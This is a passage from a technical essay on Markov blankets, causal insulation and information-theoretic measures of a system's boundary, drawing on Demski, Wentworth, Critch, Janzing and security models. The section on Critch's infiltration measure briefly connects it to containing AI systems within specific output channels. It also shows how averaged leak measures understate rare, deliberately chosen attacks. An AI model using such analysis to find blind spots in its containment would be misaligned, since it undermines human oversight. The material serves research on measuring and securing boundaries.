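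The two radios show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the inner radio prints each broadcast a minute after the outer one. The outer slip then predicts the next inner slip, so the method classes it as a sensory state, through which the outside acts on the inside. But forging the outer slip does nothing to the inner one. The masked bit produces the opposite error. Suppose the lamp responds a minute after somebody sets the outer switch, and a new hidden coin toss masks each setting. Knowing the switch's position then never helps predict the lamp, so the method finds no sensory state, even though each setting determines whether the lamp is on.

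Recording the broadcast or the coin tosses would correct both errors. For a cell, the record would have to include everything that acts on both the interior and the surroundings, such as temperature and light.

The same limitation applies to an organism's own beliefs, which the free energy principle describes as probabilities of outside states given the blanket. Suppose a timer switches on a light and then releases food. A rat that sees the light come on has good reason to expect food, but not if it switched on the light itself by pressing a lever. To choose its actions well, the rat needs to know the effects of do(light), which it cannot learn from how often light and food occur together.

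## A boundary that moves: the grasshopper argument

In the examples so far, the boundary was a fixed list of variables, such as a sensor reading or the state of a membrane. A fixed list is hard to specify for something that moves in response to its surroundings. In 2023 Abram Demski published an argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets cannot mark the boundary of such a thing. He aimed it mainly at Andrew Critch, who uses a version of the Markov blanket to describe agents' boundaries.

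### The argument

The argument uses a causal graph whose nodes are small regions of space-time, so each node records what is in one small place for one short moment. A grasshopper sitting in the grass jumps left if a shadow falls on its right, and right if a shadow falls on its left.

A grasshopper that never moved would occupy the same few nodes at every moment, so we could take those nodes as the inside and the layer of nodes around them as the blanket. The same works for a grasshopper that crawls along a predictable path, because we know in advance which nodes it will occupy. But the jumping grasshopper occupies the nodes on the left only if the shadow falls on the right. An inside that includes both landing places always includes some empty air, and one that includes neither loses the grasshopper after the jump. Each of these sets of nodes has a blanket that screens it off from the rest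 of the graph, but none of them corresponds to the grasshopper.

Screening off is a claim about the probabilities of everything that might happen, so the same set of nodes has to work whichever way the grasshopper jumps. Waiting to see the jump before choosing the nodes doesn't remove this requirement. For an observer who already knows what every region contains, any set of nodes trivially screens off, because there is nothing left to learn.

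Demski saw one solution, to draw a graph with a node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But anyone who can draw that graph has already identified the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to what he calls *structural* blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including a *derived* variable computed from many nodes. One such variable is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is.

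Suppose the skin is either warm or cold, and the core of the body matches it 90 per cent of the time, whichever side the grasshopper lands on. Let B be the state of the skin, I the state of the core, and O the position of the shadow. If the skin is warm, the core is warm with probability 0.9, and learning where the shadow fell does not change that probability. So B screens off I from O, even though no fixed set of nodes contains the skin and nothing else.

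Computing B requires a rule that finds the skin in every possible state of the world. Wentworth thought Eisenstat's argument still had some force, because someone who has such a rule presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He is right that the modeller need not know the location, because the rule covers every possible world and can be used without knowing which one is actual. But the rule still has to recognise a grasshopper, and the definition of a blanket doesn't include a way to do that.

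*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* describes an algorithm for learning such rules from data. It labels each small part of a system as inside, boundary or outside, and the labels can change over time. It looks for labels under which the inside and the outside interact only through the boundary, and it favours those that make the system's large-scale behaviour simple to describe. In simulations, it correctly labelled a cell and a burning fuse, whose boundary moves as the fuse burns. According to the paper, a blanket by itself shows only one possible way to divide a system, so the objects the algorithm identifies depend largely on its preference for simplicity.

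Demski accepted Wentworth's reply and withdrew the general claim. He wrote that he had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he wanted an agent's boundary to have inputs and outputs, which are causal notions, and he saw no obvious way to recover them from variables unrelated to a causal graph.

### Setting the temperature of the skin

In the graph of regions, do(b) is ambiguous for the skin, because skin temperature is not a node and so has no function of its own for an intervention to replace. To set the skin to 30 degrees, someone has to change the regions, and there are many ways to do that. They could point a lamp at the grasshopper, blow warm air over it, or carry it to a sunny stone. Each brings the skin to 30 degrees, but the effects on the inside differ because the lamp also dazzles the grasshopper, the air dries it out, and the stone may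 be far from food.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an intervention ambiguous. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL cholesterol, each of which is either low or high. HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL in 40 per cent, independently. The table gives the probability of heart disease in two versions of the example.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if HDL protects and LDL harms | Risk if only the total matters |
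|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose HDL protects and LDL harms. In the population, 12 per cent have medium total cholesterol because of high HDL, with a risk of 0.1, and 32 per cent because of high LDL, with a risk of 0.8. The risk among people observed to have a medium total is therefore (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 = 0.61. But if a doctor sets the total to medium, the risk becomes 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind the treatment raises. Unlike the conditional probability, the interventional probability has no value until someone specifies the treatment. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure only the effect of whichever treatment it used.

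If only the total matters, every way of setting it to medium gives a risk of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines point out that the total then screens off heart disease from HDL and LDL. So in this model, an intervention on a derived variable has a definite effect only if the variable screens off the effect from the variable's components.

Even then, the intervention may be ambiguous for a different effect. In their model, high HDL raises the probability of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore make that probability either 0.2 or 0.9, depending on whether HDL is high, even if that difference barely affects the heart.

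When a boundary variable can be set to the same value in different ways, whether it insulates at all can depend on which way is used. Imagine a box with two valves, one to the open air and one to an empty, sealed tank. B is a dial that shows how many valves are open. O is 1 if there is smoke outside, and I is 1 if there is smoke in the box, where a faulty part produces some on 10 per cent of days. In normal operation only the tank valve ever opens. The dial then reads 0 or 1, and at either reading the chance of smoke in the box is 0.1 whether or not there is smoke outside, so B screens off I from O. If someone sets the dial to 1 by opening the tank valve, the box stays insulated. If they open the air valve instead, the dial also reads 1, but smoke outside gets in. Whether B insulates I therefore depends on which valve is opened, even though B screens off I from O in normal operation.

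### Causal abstraction

A commenter on Demski's argument suggested that *causal abstraction* could restore the missing causal structure. The method relates a detailed causal model of a system to a coarse one through a function, usually written τ, that translates each detailed state into a coarse state. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains the requirement, which Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues formalised in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). There are two ways to predict what happens when somebody sets a coarse variable:

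- find a corresponding intervention on the detailed variables, work out its result, and translate the result with τ;
- make the intervention directly in the coarse model.

The models are causally consistent if both ways give the same distribution for every intervention and combination of interventions. A coarse model with the two variables "total" and "heart disease" meets this condition when only total cholesterol matters to the heart. If HDL protects and LDL harms, no such model can meet it, because it would have to predict a single risk for a medium total, where the detailed model gives two.

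One way to pass the test is to choose coarse variables specifically for it. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) puts two detailed states of a cause into the same class only if they have the same effect. When only the total matters, this rule merges the two medium states and recovers total cholesterol. When HDL protects and LDL harms, all four states have different effects, so the rule merges nothing and yields no coarse variable.

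Another way is to restrict the interventions, as Beckers and Halpern do in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In one of their examples, the detailed variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model describes its energy. Changing the mass alters both kinetic and potential energy, by amounts that depend on the velocity and height, so the coarse model works only if nobody may intervene on the mass. Similarly, the dial on the box would insulate if the rules excluded opening the air valve. Such rules make the claim of insulation definite, but the claim then covers only people who follow them.

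Abstraction also needs care when the boundary moves. In what Beckers and Halpern call a *constructive* abstraction, each coarse variable has its own separate block of detailed variables, and τ computes it from that block alone. The grasshopper's skin has no such block, because it lies in the left-hand regions after one jump and the right-hand regions after the other. Wentworth describes the same difficulty with fluids in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. One can describe a fluid by following each particle, or by recording the mass and momentum at each fixed place. The two descriptions contain the same information, but if we follow particles, the ones that contribute to the density at a given place change as they move. He later concluded that the step from particles to fluid does not meet even Beckers and Halpern's looser definition, and that the definition is probably useful in fewer cases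 than he had thought.

Wentworth did find a case that he believes meets the looser definition without fixed blocks. Its detailed model contains scrambled variables and another variable that records how they are scrambled, and its coarse model contains the same variables unscrambled. The grasshopper's position is similar to the scrambling variable because it determines which region's temperature is the skin's. In Wentworth's case, anyone who sets an unscrambled variable must also set the scrambling. For the grasshopper, this would mean holding it in a known place before setting its skin temperature. Bringing every region to 30 degrees would remove the need to hold it there, but would change the outside as well as the boundary. A lamp that tracked the grasshopper would avoid both problems, but its beam would follow the grasshopper, so it would not be an intervention that sets fixed nodes to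 fixed values.

A successful abstraction can turn a model that predicts interventions correctly into one that does not. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example, using an abstraction of Beckers and Halpern's kind.

One could settle for an approximate match. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures how far the two predictions differ, and a commenter on Wentworth's review recommends the paper's use of a probability distribution over interventions. A model of room temperature doesn't need to handle someone freezing half the room and burning the other half so that the average comes out right, and the distribution would give little weight to such rare and contrived interventions.

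The choice of weights matters, however. If we weight the two ways of having medium cholesterol by how often they occur in the population, the predicted risk after an intervention is 0.61, the same as under passive observation. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns that defining an intervention on an aggregate in this way can make confounding look like a causal effect. Defining interventions on both O and B this way would turn the formula for causal insulation back into the formula for screening off. The wall between the two radios would then count as letting influence through, because the slips on its two sides agree.

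### Starting from the available actions

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) points out that the usual definition of an intervention is circular. An action counts as an intervention on X if it affects everything else only through X, but checking that requires the causal graph that interventions were supposed to define. Sometimes one can check by opening a device and following its wires, but one can't do this for a quantity such as gross national product.

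They propose to start from a list of *elementary actions* and derive the causal graph from it. For two variables, X causes Y if every action on the list is of one of these kinds:

- it changes the distribution of X and leaves P(y | x) as it was;
- it changes P(y | x) and leaves the distribution of X as it was.

*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives an example that fits this definition well. A resistor of 1,000 ohms carries a current of 1 milliamp at 1 volt. The available actions are turning the knob on the power supply and swapping the resistor. If the supply fixes the voltage, turning the knob changes voltage and current in proportion, while a resistor of 2,000 ohms halves the current without affecting the voltage, so voltage causes current. If the supply fixes the current, the new resistor doubles the voltage and leaves the current unchanged, so current causes voltage. The two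 circuits give identical readings before anyone acts, but only in the second is the current insulated from a change of resistor. Supplies that fix the current usually do so by feedback, so this is insulation by regulation, as with the thermostat.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia also show that the direction of influence between averages can depend on who is acting. In the letters used here, let the outside be the average of O₁ and O₂ and the inside the average of I₁ and I₂, with these connections:

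O₁ → I₁ and I₂ → O₂

Each effect is an exact copy of its cause. Adding 2 to O₁ raises both the outside and inside averages by 1, while adding 2 to O₂ raises the outside average by 1 but changes nothing inside. So whether the outside affects the inside depends on which of the two variables people can change. Averaging doesn't cause this problem if every outside variable has the same total effect on the inside, because then it doesn't matter which one someone changes.

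A list of elementary actions would determine what do(b) means for the grasshopper. If the only way to warm the skin is to point a lamp at it, then setting the skin to 30 degrees means pointing the lamp, and an experiment can test whether the inside still responds to the outside. But the result depends on the list as much as on the grasshopper, so an experimenter with a longer list may get a different result.

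The method also has some odd results, which Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and the only actions are to exchange a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and to add or remove a red ball. By their definition the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones, because some actions change red alone and none changes blue alone. If people could add and remove blue balls instead of red, the causal arrow would point the other way. In a long series of colours, where each can be exchanged only for its neighbours, every arrow reverses if people can add and remove balls of the last colour instead of the first. This conflicts with the usual idea that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism. The result seems acceptable for an urn, where nothing else would give the arrows a direction, but it seems a poor reason to redraw the arrows of a membrane whose physical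 mechanisms we know.

### Why screening off survives more easily

Once we have a probability for every possible state of the world, any variables we compute from those states have conditional probabilities. Whether B screens off I from O therefore has a definite answer, however strange the variables are. Renaming the values of all three doesn't change that answer. If B screens off I from O, it still does when we replace I or O with a coarser description. But it may not if we replace B with a coarser description, as happened with the radio station's unreliable log.

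Causal insulation still holds under a coarser description of the inside, because we only have to observe the inside. But we have to set O and B, and a coarser description of either can leave several ways to set it. Wentworth's reply therefore preserves Markov blankets as boundaries in the informational sense, but leaves open whether they also causally insulate the inside.

Screening off survives the grasshopper argument partly because it is a weak condition. If B can be any derived variable, we can choose a complete record of the outside, which trivially screens off the inside from the outside. We therefore need another criterion to pick out the useful boundaries. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives one for the case of two people who make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Applied to a boundary, it requires that B screen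 off I from O and that someone could work out B from I alone, and also from O alone.

They prove that if I and O each determine B, then any other variable that screens off I from O also determines B. This is because B is then information that I and O share, and any variable that screens off one from the other must contain that information. The converse also holds. I and O each trivially screen off I from O, so if every variable that does this determines B, then I and O must each determine B. Both results hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately.

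The requirement is strict. The sensor in the window screens off the heating controller from the weather, but knowing the weather still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the sensor's reading, and knowing the controller's state leaves 0.29 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be read from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, distant chunks are independent. These conditions concern only probabilities and don't determine what it would mean to set the temperature. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of today's outdoor air temperature influencing tomorrow's. The temperature next to the thermometer is nearly the same as the average over the whole region, as long as people only observe them. Heating the whole region would change tomorrow's weather, but heating only the litre of air around the thermometer would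 have almost no effect.

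## Critch's measure of infiltration

The grasshopper argument was aimed mainly at Andrew Critch, who had proposed a way to measure how badly a boundary leaks. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, assumes that someone has already divided the world into a living system and its environment, and counts the bits that enter the system without passing through its senses. He wanted to use the measure on AI safety problems such as containment, which means restricting an AI system to specific output channels. He also hoped AI systems could learn to respect the boundaries of humanity as a whole.

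### Four parts of a world

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. Every state is a complete description of the world at that moment, and it splits into four parts that leave nothing out and count nothing twice:

- the *viscera* V, which are the inside of the system;
- the *active boundary* A, the features of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as a cell's movements;
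- the *passive boundary* P, the features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls, such as the state of a cell's receptors;
- the *environment* E, which is everything else.

In the letters used here, V is I, E is O, and A and P together are B. Writing Mut(X; Y | Z) for the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z, the two measures are

Infiltration = Agg Mut((Iₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Oₜ | Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

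Exfiltration = Agg Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁); Iₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Oₜ).

Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information that the present outside gives about the system's next state and next action, for someone who already knows the present inside and boundary. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from the inside to the outside.

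Suppose a fair coin is flipped outside the system at every step, a sensor P copies the result one step later, and the inside copies the sensor one step after that. A bit enters the system at every step, but infiltration is zero because the sensor's present reading determines the next state of the inside. If the inside bypasses the sensor and copies the coin directly, infiltration rises to 1 bit.

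Critch defines a *decision rule* as a rule that takes the present inside and boundary and gives probabilities for the next inside and the next action, ignoring the outside. If some decision rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration is zero. One score he suggests for an imperfect rule is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of bits lost by predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. With that score, the infiltration at each step equals the error of the best possible rule at that step, so it measures in bits how much worse predictions get when they ignore the outside.

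The result depends on how the boundary is split into A and P. For example, people may be able to push a door from either side. If the door's position belongs to A, a push from outside counts as infiltration, and if it belongs to P, a push from inside counts as exfiltration. Scott Garrabrant, who otherwise liked the proposal, doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs naturally to either A or P. Critch suggested deciding with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors. That would settle where the door belongs, but a door pushed equally from both sides would still produce either infiltration or exfiltration.

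### Where the measure agrees with causation

Critch writes that a boundary "approximately causally separates" the inside from the rest of the world, and he draws the separation as a Pearl-style causal diagram. But conditional mutual information measures association, and neither formula contains a do() operator.

The formulas are still much closer to causal insulation than screening off at a single moment is, partly because they measure each direction separately. For example, the lamp in the leaky box is not screened off from the photocell outside. If the lamp switches on or off at random at every step and the photocell responds one step later, exfiltration is 0.108 bits and infiltration is zero, which is correct in both directions.

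The other reason is that the formula for infiltration conditions on the present state of the inside as well as the boundary. Two flats that share a smoke alarm are dependent once we know that the alarm is sounding. But if we also know whether there is smoke in the inner flat now, knowing about the outer flat doesn't help us predict the state of the inner flat a minute later.

Two conditions make the agreement exact. The first is that the four parts contain everything, as Critch assumes. Anything in the past that influenced both sides can then affect the next state only through the present one, so no common cause is missing, and Rule 2 of the do-calculus lets us exchange observations for actions:

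P(iₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | iₜ, aₜ, pₜ, oₜ) = P(iₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | do(iₜ, aₜ, pₜ, oₜ)).

The second condition is that the noise in each part is independent of the noise in the others, which rules out influence within a single step. If the inside copied the new coin within the same step, Iₜ₊₁ would equal Oₜ₊₁. The previous coin Oₜ would give no information about Iₜ₊₁, so infiltration would be zero even though the outside determined the inside.

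When both conditions hold, the observed transition probabilities are the causal mechanism, and zero infiltration means that the outside has no direct influence on the inside. But the equation holds only for combinations of i, a, p and o that actually occur, and this restriction can hide any amount of direct influence.

### A setting that never changes

A computer in a locked room stores a one-bit setting. Every minute, its software overwrites the setting with the one on a server outside. Somebody chose the server's setting years ago by tossing a coin, copied it to the computer by hand, and has not touched either since:

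- Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ;
- Iₜ₊₁ = Oₜ.

The two settings are always the same, so anyone who knows the computer's setting knows the server's too. Infiltration is therefore zero. Yet the outside controls the inside completely, because if someone changed the setting on the server, the computer's setting would change within a minute, whatever it had been before.

A second computer has software that leaves the setting alone, so Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ. It produces exactly the same records as the first, so no analysis of the records can tell the two apart, however long they run. The decision rule "keep the present setting" predicts both computers perfectly, though it describes only the second one's software.

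The heater that exactly cancels the weather would have zero infiltration for the same reason.

Suppose that the server's setting changes with probability ε each minute. The infiltration of the copying computer is then the entropy of whether it changes. With the same copying software, the infiltration is 0.0114 bits if ε is 0.001, 1 bit if ε is 0.5, and zero if the setting changes every minute, because the change is then predictable.

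### A rare attack

In the copying computer, the outside never did anything that the inside could not have predicted. An attack that almost never happens causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose that a device outside can flip a bit stored inside. At each step it fires (O = 1) with probability 0.001, independently of everything else, so that Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ XOR Oₜ. Someone who knows the stored bit before and after a step knows whether the device fired, so infiltration equals the entropy of the firing:

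0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0114 bits.

A weak but constant influence gives almost the same number. If the bit flips with probability 43.7 per cent when a fair coin outside lands one way and 56.3 per cent when it lands the other, infiltration is 0.0115 bits. But someone who controlled the coin would have little influence over the bit, whereas someone who controlled the device could set the stored bit to either value.

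*Channel capacity* separates the two cases. It is the most information that could pass if someone chose the best distribution of inputs. For the device it is 1 bit, and for the coin it is still only 0.0115 bits. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe mutual information as a measure of factual influence and capacity as a measure of potential influence. They prefer mutual information because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason when the aim is to describe how a system usually behaves, but a poor one when somebody hostile may choose the inputs.

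Infiltration therefore measures violations that occur, weighted by how often they occur, while capacity measures a vulnerability that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Even as a measure of violations, infiltration has two limitations:

- It is an average over possible histories, so it doesn't show whether an attack took place in a particular one. For that, one can look at the terms that make up the average. A step in which the device fires contributes log₂(1/0.001) = 9.97 bits, and any other step contributes 0.0014 bits.
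- It measures surprise. If the device fired at every step, the stored bit would never be left alone, and infiltration would be zero.

Taking the maximum over time instead of the average does not solve the problem of rarity. It helps if the danger is concentrated at a known moment. For example, if an attack can happen only at step 500, and has an even chance of happening then, the maximum is 1 bit, while the average over 1,000 steps is 0.001 bits. But if an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at every step, the maximum and the average are both 0.0114 bits, even though the device has a 63 per cent chance of firing at least once in 1,000 steps.

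### Missing variables and the length of a step

Critch's states contain everything in the world, but actual records never do, and a missing variable can raise or lower infiltration. The delayed radio example gives a misleading result here, as it did with the method of causal blankets. If the records leave out the broadcast, infiltration is 0.32 bits, although neither slip of paper affects the other.

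A missing variable can also hide influence. For the masked lamp, infiltration is 1 bit if the records include the switch in the cellar and zero if they don't. If the mask is not a switch but fresh random noise at each step, even a complete description of the present state doesn't reveal the influence.

Measured infiltration also depends on how long a time step is. Critch leaves the length open and doubts that it is crucial, but the example of the sensor that passes a coin toss to the inside suggests that it matters. The toss takes one step to reach the sensor and another to reach the inside. If we record only every second step, the toss reaches the inside by the next record, but the sensor reading recorded alongside the toss is of the previous toss. Infiltration therefore rises from zero to 1 bit, even though all the information still passes through the sensor. When steps are longer than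 the sensor's reaction time, ordinary perception is counted as infiltration.

Very short steps have the opposite effect. If the device that flips the stored bit fires with probability 0.001 per second, recording the system ten times a second instead of once lowers the average infiltration per step from 0.0114 to 0.0015 bits. Infiltration values are comparable only if they are measured over steps of the same length.

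### Searching for agents in raw data

These problems also arise in practice. Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled time series, such as the recorded variables of a simulation. It works in five steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly ever change.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket over one time step, tolerating up to ε bits of remaining mutual information.
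4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Label each variable in a cluster as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

The tolerance ε is necessary because every real boundary leaks. But with any tolerance above 0.0114 bits, a leak as rare as the one in the previous example would count as no leak.

Zarncke tested the program on simulated machines in a shared environment. It merged agents that shared resources, and also machines that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places that responded to the sun in the same way. Like the computer and its server, these panels always agreed, so the program could not tell them apart from the data. The program also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke altered the simulated machines to avoid such changes. That was reasonable for a first demonstration, but it meant the test left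 out rare changes, which are the events that matter most for security.

Zarncke also warns that an overlooked common cause could put a boundary in the wrong place, and notes that interventions would reveal the causal structure. He adds that people test whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades. He left interventions out of the project.

### Which histories count

In 2024 Dalcy gave up trying to build on Critch's measure because infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world, and it is unclear which distribution to use. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life in which blob-like patterns can glide across a grid. A sturdy glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive many possible events, such as being hit by a bullet.

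One could calculate infiltration for worlds containing only a glider moving in a random direction. But hardly anything happens in such worlds, so many arbitrary divisions into an inside and an outside would also have low infiltration. Including bullets and other patterns would rule out these arbitrary boundaries, but someone has to decide which threats to include and how likely they are. Dalcy thought that a world arranged so precisely that everything in it dissolves into noise should get little weight, but found it hard to justify this without appealing to personal judgement.

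For the physical world, Critch's definition specifies a distribution, which follows from the initial state and the laws that take each state to the next. Dalcy granted that this might settle the matter in principle. But nobody can calculate that distribution, and even the true one may contain too little variety. In the example of the copying computer, the correct value of infiltration is zero if nobody ever changes the server's setting.

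Dalcy concluded that the distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. A history that includes a bullet should get some probability because one of these mechanisms could produce it. It would then be better to start from a causal model of the mechanisms, which an experimenter could also use to choose interventions worth trying. Dalcy guessed that informational and causal separation would need separate measures.

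### Changing the mechanisms

Dalcy modelled such experiments on a method from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. To test this, they give every variable in a causal model a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. An experimenter can then change a variable on one occasion or its mechanism on every occasion.

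Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left. The mechanism of its choice responds to the mechanism that places the cheese, and Kenton and colleagues use such responses to identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, without warning, the mouse cannot adapt.

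The same kind of experiment distinguishes the two computers. If we replace the server's mechanism, "keep the setting", with one that draws a new setting at random every minute, the copying computer's infiltration rises from zero to 1 bit, while the other computer's stays at zero.

But finding agents is a different task from finding boundaries. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Yet the thermostat alone still has a boundary, with a casing, a sensor and an output. Critch similarly avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic. Dalcy's proposal can use the practice of intervening on mechanisms from *Discovering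 Agents* more than the paper's criterion for agency.

### Information measured with interventions

Two older measures are also in bits but use interventions instead of observations. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) compares the first, *information flow*, to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. The second, the *causal strength* of Janzing and colleagues, treats each arrow in a causal graph as a wire and measures how much would change if someone cut it.

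Cutting an arrow leaves the variable it pointed to without that input. Janzing and colleagues replace the input with random values that occur as often as the original ones but are unrelated to anything else. Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to the infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wants one.

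For one step of Critch's chain, let i stand for the present inside and boundary together, and i′ for the next inside and action. With the wire from the outside cut, the next state has the distribution

M(i′ | i) = Σₒ P(o) × P(i′ | do(i), do(o)).

Both measures are averages of log₂ [P(i′ | do(i), do(o)) / M(i′ | i)]. Causal strength weights each combination of i and o by its frequency, P(i, o), while information flow weights it by P(i) × P(o), as if someone had set i and o independently.

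In the copying computer, P(i′ | do(i), do(o)) is 1 for the setting that the server holds, and M is 1/2. Their ratio is always 2, so both measures give 1 bit. In the computer that keeps its own setting, the ratio is always 1, so both measures give zero.

Infiltration has the same form, with P(i′ | i) in place of M. Janzing and colleagues describe the difference between the two as cutting an arrow versus ignoring it. An observer who ignores the server can still predict the copying computer from its own past, because the past setting also came from the server. They prove that causal strength equals the conditional mutual information plus a nonnegative term that is zero if the causes are independent. If the state is complete, infiltration is therefore at most the causal strength.

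Ay and Polani also describe an intermediate case. Suppose the computer keeps its setting when the server agrees and picks a new one at random when the server disagrees. The two never disagree, so the records are the same as before. Information flow is now 0.31 bits, while causal strength is 0.42 bits because it gives no weight to disagreements that never occur. The table compares the measures in bits per step. Capacity is calculated with the inside's present state set to a fixed value.

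| System | Infiltration | Information flow | Causal strength | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that copies the server | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer that keeps its own setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer that picks at random if the server disagrees | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Device that rarely flips a bit | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 1 |
| Coin with a weak, constant influence | 0.0115 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |

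The interventional measures correct the failure with the copying computer but not the one with the rare attack. They address only half of Dalcy's objection, because they no longer depend on the correlation between the outside and the inside but still weight each value of O by how often it occurs. Only capacity does not depend on the distribution of histories at all, and it treats an attack that nobody could carry out in practice the same as one that anybody could.

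Another weakness of information flow is that it can be zero despite a causal influence when the variables being set also determine the outside. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, translated into the letters used here, B is a fair coin, O copies B, and I = O XOR B. Setting B also sets O to the same value, so information flow from O to I with B set is zero. But setting O separately would change I, and causal strength is 1 bit. Ay and Polani state that zero flow implies causal independence as long as every value of the variables being set has positive probability. That condition holds here but is not enough, because the values of O must also remain possible once B is set. Critch's chain avoids the problem, since the parts of a state at one moment do not influence each other. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) proposes a different version of information flow, which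 obeys a causal form of the chain rule by which mutual information from several variables adds up.

Both measures require probabilities for combinations that may never occur. Those probabilities can't be found from records, so someone has to run an experiment or know the mechanism. For the copying computer, it would be enough to change the server's setting once or read a few lines of its software.

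An experimenter also has to decide which wires to cut together. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender who transmits the same bit along several wires to a receiver who accepts the majority value. With three wires, cutting any one changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. Each wire therefore has a causal strength of zero, although the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Someone who tests a boundary by cutting one wire at a time could conclude that no wire matters, even though the outside determines what happens inside.

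## How computer security and data privacy chose between the two

Computer scientists had to choose between influence and inference long before Critch did. In computer security, a military computer may hold secret files and also serve users without clearance. In data privacy, a statistical office publishes figures that it computes from confidential answers. Both fields are concerned with what information gets out, so in this section I stands for the secret inputs and O for what the public sees.

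### Deleting the secret commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave security a causal definition. They model a computer as a machine with a set of states. Each command from a user moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines what every user sees. Take any sequence w of commands from all users, and delete the commands of some group G. The group is *noninterfering* with a user u if, for every w,

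what u sees after w = what u sees after w without G's commands.

Deleting the commands is an intervention on the group. The other users' commands stay fixed, so they correspond to B. Noninterference is therefore outward causal insulation, stated without probabilities.

One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples is a file that some users can create, write, modify and delete. If those commands don't interfere with a user u, nobody can use them to change what u reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, it will always appear to u not to exist, even after somebody has created it.

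Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not cover breaches through inference, in which someone deduces unauthorised information from information they are allowed to see. SRI, the research institute where they worked, says noninterference has been successful as a formal basis for military systems that serve users with different clearances.

### Ruling out a secret

David Sutherland's *nondeducibility* (1986) is about what the public can work out. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, explains his model in terms of possible worlds. Every possible run of the system is a world, and a piece of information is a function that gives each world a value. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, restates the condition with probabilities. No information flows if, for every secret input i and every public observation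 o that can occur,

P(i | o) > 0.

In other words, nothing the public sees ever rules out a secret input that was possible beforehand.

McLean describes a small system that satisfies noninterference but not nondeducibility. A public clerk types 1, 2 or 3. The system shows the number to a clerk with clearance, who must type a different one, and the public clerk sees nothing more. Noninterference holds because deleting the cleared clerk's entry changes nothing on the public clerk's screen. Nondeducibility fails because a public clerk who typed 2 knows that the secret number is not 2.

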